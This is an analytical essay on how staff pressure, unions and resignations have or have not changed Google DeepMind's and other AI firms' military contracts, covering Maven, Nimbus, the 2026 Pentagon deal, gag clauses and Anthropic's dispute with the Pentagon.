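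Prospect's agreement with Google in November 2026 gives the union much less than recognition would. Prospect can contact staff in person and online and hold sessions on membership benefits at Google's offices, including King's Cross, where DeepMind is based. Google doesn't have to negotiate with it about anything. Google said it had made the agreement "to comply with the new UK workplace legislation" (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*).

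The legislation gives independent unions a right of access, which took effect on 30 October. An employer that breaches an access agreement can face a penalty of up to £75,000 the first time and up to £500,000 from the third breach onwards. Unions can use the right to recruit members or support collective bargaining, but not to organise strikes. According to Stan, Prospect hopes to sign up enough people to seek recognition and gain a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI at work.

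The CAC can't accept a claim if another independent union already has recognition for any worker in the proposed unit. So if Google voluntarily recognised Prospect for even a few DeepMind staff before the CAC accepted the November claim from the CWU and Unite, it would block that claim. There is no sign that Google or Prospect intends this.

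## Has pressure from staff changed what AI companies do?

Pressure from staff has changed what AI companies do a few times, mostly when the companies had little to lose by giving way. Google dropped a small Pentagon contract in 2018 and relaxed its employment contracts in 2026, but its staff have not got it to leave Project Nimbus and could not stop the later Pentagon deal.

Staff have leverage when the company would struggle to replace them, when they can act together, and when they can make it lose more than it would by giving in. A company that gives in can lose much more than the contract, because the customer may retaliate and managers may fear further demands. Managers also have to believe the threat. Employees give up little by signing a petition, so managers learn from it how many people are unhappy but not how many would leave.

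### Project Maven

More than 4,000 Google employees, some of them senior engineers, signed a letter in 2018 asking the company to end its work on Maven, according to Truthout's *Google Employees Resign Over Artificial Intelligence Contract With Department of Defense*. Some resigned when they got no response. In May, Fortune (2018) reported that researchers and workers at other technology companies had campaigned too. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract.

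Staff probably deserve most of the credit for Google's change of course, because the company had defended Project Maven until they revolted. But Google had little to lose. Its head of cloud computing told employees that the contract was worth about $9 million, although colleagues expected far more in later years, according to leaked emails. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including the data analysis company Palantir.

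The revolt may also have led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract that year. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, attributes the decision to the AI Principles, which Google wrote after the protests. Google said at the time that it couldn't be sure the work would fit the Principles, and that it lacked some of the certifications it needed. It may have expected to lose the contract and cited the Principles as a more dignified reason to withdraw.

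Google then made another revolt harder to organise. It shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, according to Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven. She spoke to Fortune for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026).

### The Nimbus dismissals and Microsoft's decision

In April 2024, employees from the campaign No Tech for Apartheid held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to demand that Google leave Project Nimbus. Police arrested nine people. Google kept the contract. It dismissed 28 employees the day after the sit-ins and, by the campaigners' count, about 50 in all. Google said everyone it dismissed had disrupted work inside its buildings, which some of them denied.

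The protesters had almost no leverage over Google. They were a tiny fraction of its workforce, they stopped work in a few rooms for a day, and they wanted Google to give up its share of a $1.2 billion contract that it may not have been free to leave. The dismissals also showed other employees that they could lose their jobs for occupying an office. DeepMind's staff wrote a letter the following month.

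Microsoft partly gave way in a similar dispute. In August 2025 The Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Employees in the campaign No Azure for Apartheid had already been protesting for more than a year. Later in August, seven people, two of them current employees, occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed several protesters, but in September it cut off the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services. It kept its other contracts with Israel's military.

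It's hard to tell how much the staff influenced Microsoft. Smith credited The Guardian's reporting and said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The journalists had given the company evidence that a customer was breaking Microsoft's existing terms, and the staff's protests had achieved little before that. But the protests had already made the subject embarrassing, and without them Microsoft might have acted more slowly or not at all. Google's staff have no comparable evidence about Nimbus.

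### The campaign against the Pentagon deal

Turner began organising against a Pentagon deal in February 2026, two months before Google signed one. He assumed Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers left, because AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. He also thought a company could easily break up a large group by offering some members bonuses to stay, which would make the others doubt that anyone would follow through. So he concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.

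More than 250 DeepMind employees signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. Dean then signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, the only senior Google executive to do so publicly. Turner met him for lunch on 17 March and proposed that he lead a body to review government contracts, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner next wrote to Hassabis, who referred the proposal to two senior policy staff. They never gave Turner an assessment, and Google signed the deal in late April.

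Turner thinks Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign. He infers that Dean made no such threat, because Google got no binding limits on what the military could do. This is a guess, since Turner doesn't disclose what Dean told him and Google might have refused to yield even to Dean. Dean left in August to found a startup with three colleagues, according to Axios, and nothing public connects his exit to the Pentagon. Google kept the deal after he left, but a departure without a demand is weak evidence of what a threat would have done.

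The campaign seems to have had more effect on the Pentagon than on Google. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March that some defence officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven. Google researchers' signatures on the Anthropic brief made the officials more worried that the company might back out again. Staff may therefore have delayed the deal, but they didn't improve its terms.

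The larger protest became public only hours before news broke that Google had signed the deal. On 27 April, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of Google's AI researchers had signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai. More than 600 employees signed, and over 20 directors and vice-presidents did so openly, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*. They asked Google to refuse all classified work, arguing that they otherwise could not know about harmful uses or stop them. They also wanted Google to disclose its existing defence contracts and set up an ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz (2026).

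Google answered in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. The letter eventually had around 1,000 signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Nolan. That is about a quarter of the Maven total, even though the company has roughly doubled in size since. The researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them.

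OpenAI made more concessions. After it agreed its own Pentagon deal in February, it faced dissent from staff, at least one senior resignation and a customer boycott of ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance, which Google's did not, although OpenAI had published less of its text. The boycott explains the concessions at least as well as staff pressure does, since OpenAI depends heavily on subscribers, who can cancel easily.

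### Resignations and attrition at DeepMind

Turner resigned after Google signed the deal. He said he knew of only one other person who had left over it, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android phone software. Mayrhofer thought the "very good" people still at Google had less and less influence over its direction, according to TechSpot.

Liguori and Kirsch followed in October. In her resignation letter, which Biddle quotes, Liguori urged colleagues to "stay human" and said she no longer expected the lab's technology to have "a net positive impact on society". She objected to the race to deploy general-purpose AI as well as to military contracts, so Google probably could not have kept her by amending the Pentagon deal.

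These departures came during one of the most damaging periods of staff losses in the lab's history, according to a Fortune reporter quoted in the magazine's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026). John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold, the lab's system for predicting protein structures, all left for Anthropic. Google was also months late with a new Gemini model. In *Behind the exit of DeepMind’s CEO* (Nolan, 2026), current and former employees said the delays, the loss of colleagues and the fight over defence work had hurt morale. Engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritise AI coding, and many in London were upset about what they saw as a shift of power to California. Google denied that power was shifting.

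So Google has good reason to worry about losing researchers, and Steinhorn's sources say its human resources staff are worried. But only a handful of people have publicly said they left because of military work, and none of the three AlphaFold researchers is known to have done so. Someone who quits for a better-paid job or a stronger lab puts no pressure on Google to change who it sells to.

Resignations can also reduce the influence of the staff who stay. One current employee told the BBC that people at the start of their careers could fill the vacancies, in "a changing of the guard", according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), which reproduces much of the interview. Another said many of those with strong feelings about the lab's ethics had already left. Staff who have left can't vote in a union ballot, and their replacements will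 have joined knowing about the Pentagon deal.

### The lifelong ban on criticising Google

Liguori had more success with DeepMind's employment contracts. In October she defied her lifelong ban on criticising Google by speaking to the BBC. Colleagues in Britain then checked their contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report of 3 November. They feared that the clause could stop researchers from warning the public about dangerous AI.

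Google's concession was narrower than some accounts suggest:

| Group | What Google has done | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| New employees | Removed the part of the ban that continues after they leave | Any restriction during employment |
| Current employees with older contracts | Made no change by 5 November | The lifelong ban |
| Former employees | Said that it does not enforce the ban | The lifelong ban, on paper |

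An executive gave staff the assurance about former employees, and a spokesperson confirmed the change for new ones. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reported that staff also wanted Google to amend the existing contracts, because an assurance leaves them unsure what they can safely say. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) confirms that those contracts had not changed by 5 November. Steinhorn reports that Google was "looking to" amend them by 1 December, but not that it had done so. Google has not disclosed how many people the lifelong ban covers. British law protects some whistleblowers regardless of their contracts, but only for certain kinds of disclosure.

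Steinhorn attributes the planned amendment to Liguori's campaign. That is plausible, given how quickly it followed her interview, but Google said only that it had "recently" changed the contracts for new employees, and it may have started doing so before she spoke. Google also had little to lose by conceding. Letting former staff criticise it loses it no customers, and suing a researcher who had warned about AI would have been terrible publicity.

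### What Anthropic's refusal cost

Anthropic's managers did what Google's staff wanted Google to do when they refused, in February 2026, to permit the Pentagon all lawful uses of the company's AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to the Internet Governance Project's *What everyone is missing about Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026). After the refusal, the Pentagon announced the supply chain designation on 27 February and gave formal notice on 4 March. *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen, 2026) calls the designation unprecedented for an American company.

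Anthropic could have lost much more than the contract. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, initially said that military contractors must stop using Anthropic's models, even in their other work, but he later backed down. A federal appeals court upheld the supply chain designation in September by two votes to one, after a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

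The penalty helps explain why Google's staff succeeded in 2018 and failed in 2026. When Google left Maven, it gave up a small contract. By April 2026, it had seen the government try to cut a rival off from much of that rival's market. Google also had more to protect, including its government cloud business and its position in antitrust cases. To succeed, staff would have had to threaten a loss greater than all of these combined.

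Anthropic's case also shows that a single refusal may have little effect on military operations. The military reportedly kept using Anthropic's model Claude in its operations in Iran after the designation (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). The case is weak evidence for the power of staff, because Anthropic's leaders made the decision and no public account suggests that employees forced them to.

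### Should staff have this power?

Kirsch argues that trust in a company's leaders cannot replace rules that bind them. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not "sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified work, because Google has no veto and can see little of what the Pentagon does. Hassabis prefers to rely on trust and doubts that an oversight board would act well under real pressure. The record of DeepMind's own ethics board, which met once, supports his doubt.

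Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure, with less transparency, and has shares and friendships tied to the company. He adds that Hassabis had a say when Google accepted terms weaker than OpenAI's. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but outsiders have no way to check, as Kirsch argues.

Turner's own proposal has some of the same weakness. In *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, he proposed a review body that could assess contracts and report annually to all AI staff, but could not block anything. Google's chief scientist would have appointed its members. Dean held that post in March but left in August, so staff would soon have had to trust someone else. The union's proposed right of moral refusal would be stronger if Google wrote it into employment contracts, because Google could not then remove it unilaterally,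 as it did the 2018 exclusions.

Critics also say that refusing is futile because rivals will supply the military anyway. Google has used this argument, and the facts mostly support it: OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have all accepted similar terms, according to Nolan. Turner accepts that xAI would still have handed over its models, but argues that Google might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown independence earlier, and that a refusal by a company of its size would have emboldened others. That may be so, but OpenAI signed within hours of Anthropic's deadline, so the coalition would have had to form very quickly. Staff who simply don't want to do the work themselves have a better answer, since their reason holds whoever else does it.

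A more principled objection is that elected governments, not engineers, should decide defence policy. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told investors in 2020 that Silicon Valley's engineers may know more than most people about software but do not know more about what justice requires. Palantir sells software to armies, but that doesn't make Karp wrong. A few hundred well-paid researchers in London have no mandate to set American or Israeli policy.

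But legislatures have left much of this policy undecided. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that officials and companies are settling the most consequential limits on military AI in contract negotiations. Tillipman calls this "regulation by contract" and considers it profoundly inadequate. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, so "all lawful uses" may include something close to mass surveillance. These are reasons for legislators to act, but they don't show that staff should fill the gap. Karp's objection applies most strongly to the demand that Google end its military contracts, and much less to a right of moral refusal, because a government can still buy the technology from people who are willing to build it.

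Staff may also lose their leverage as AI takes over more of the research. Laura Nolan says layoffs and cost-cutting have already weakened technology workers, and that companies hope AI will replace engineers. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune agreed that automation had made a revolt like the one over Maven harder. Liguori told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini still need constant maintenance by people, so their makers "cannot afford strikes". She is probably right for now about the people who keep Gemini running, but no strike has tested her claim, and each improvement in automated research means a strike would do Google less harm. A right that staff secured in their contracts while they were hard to replace could remain after they became easier to replace, though it would protect only those who still had jobs.
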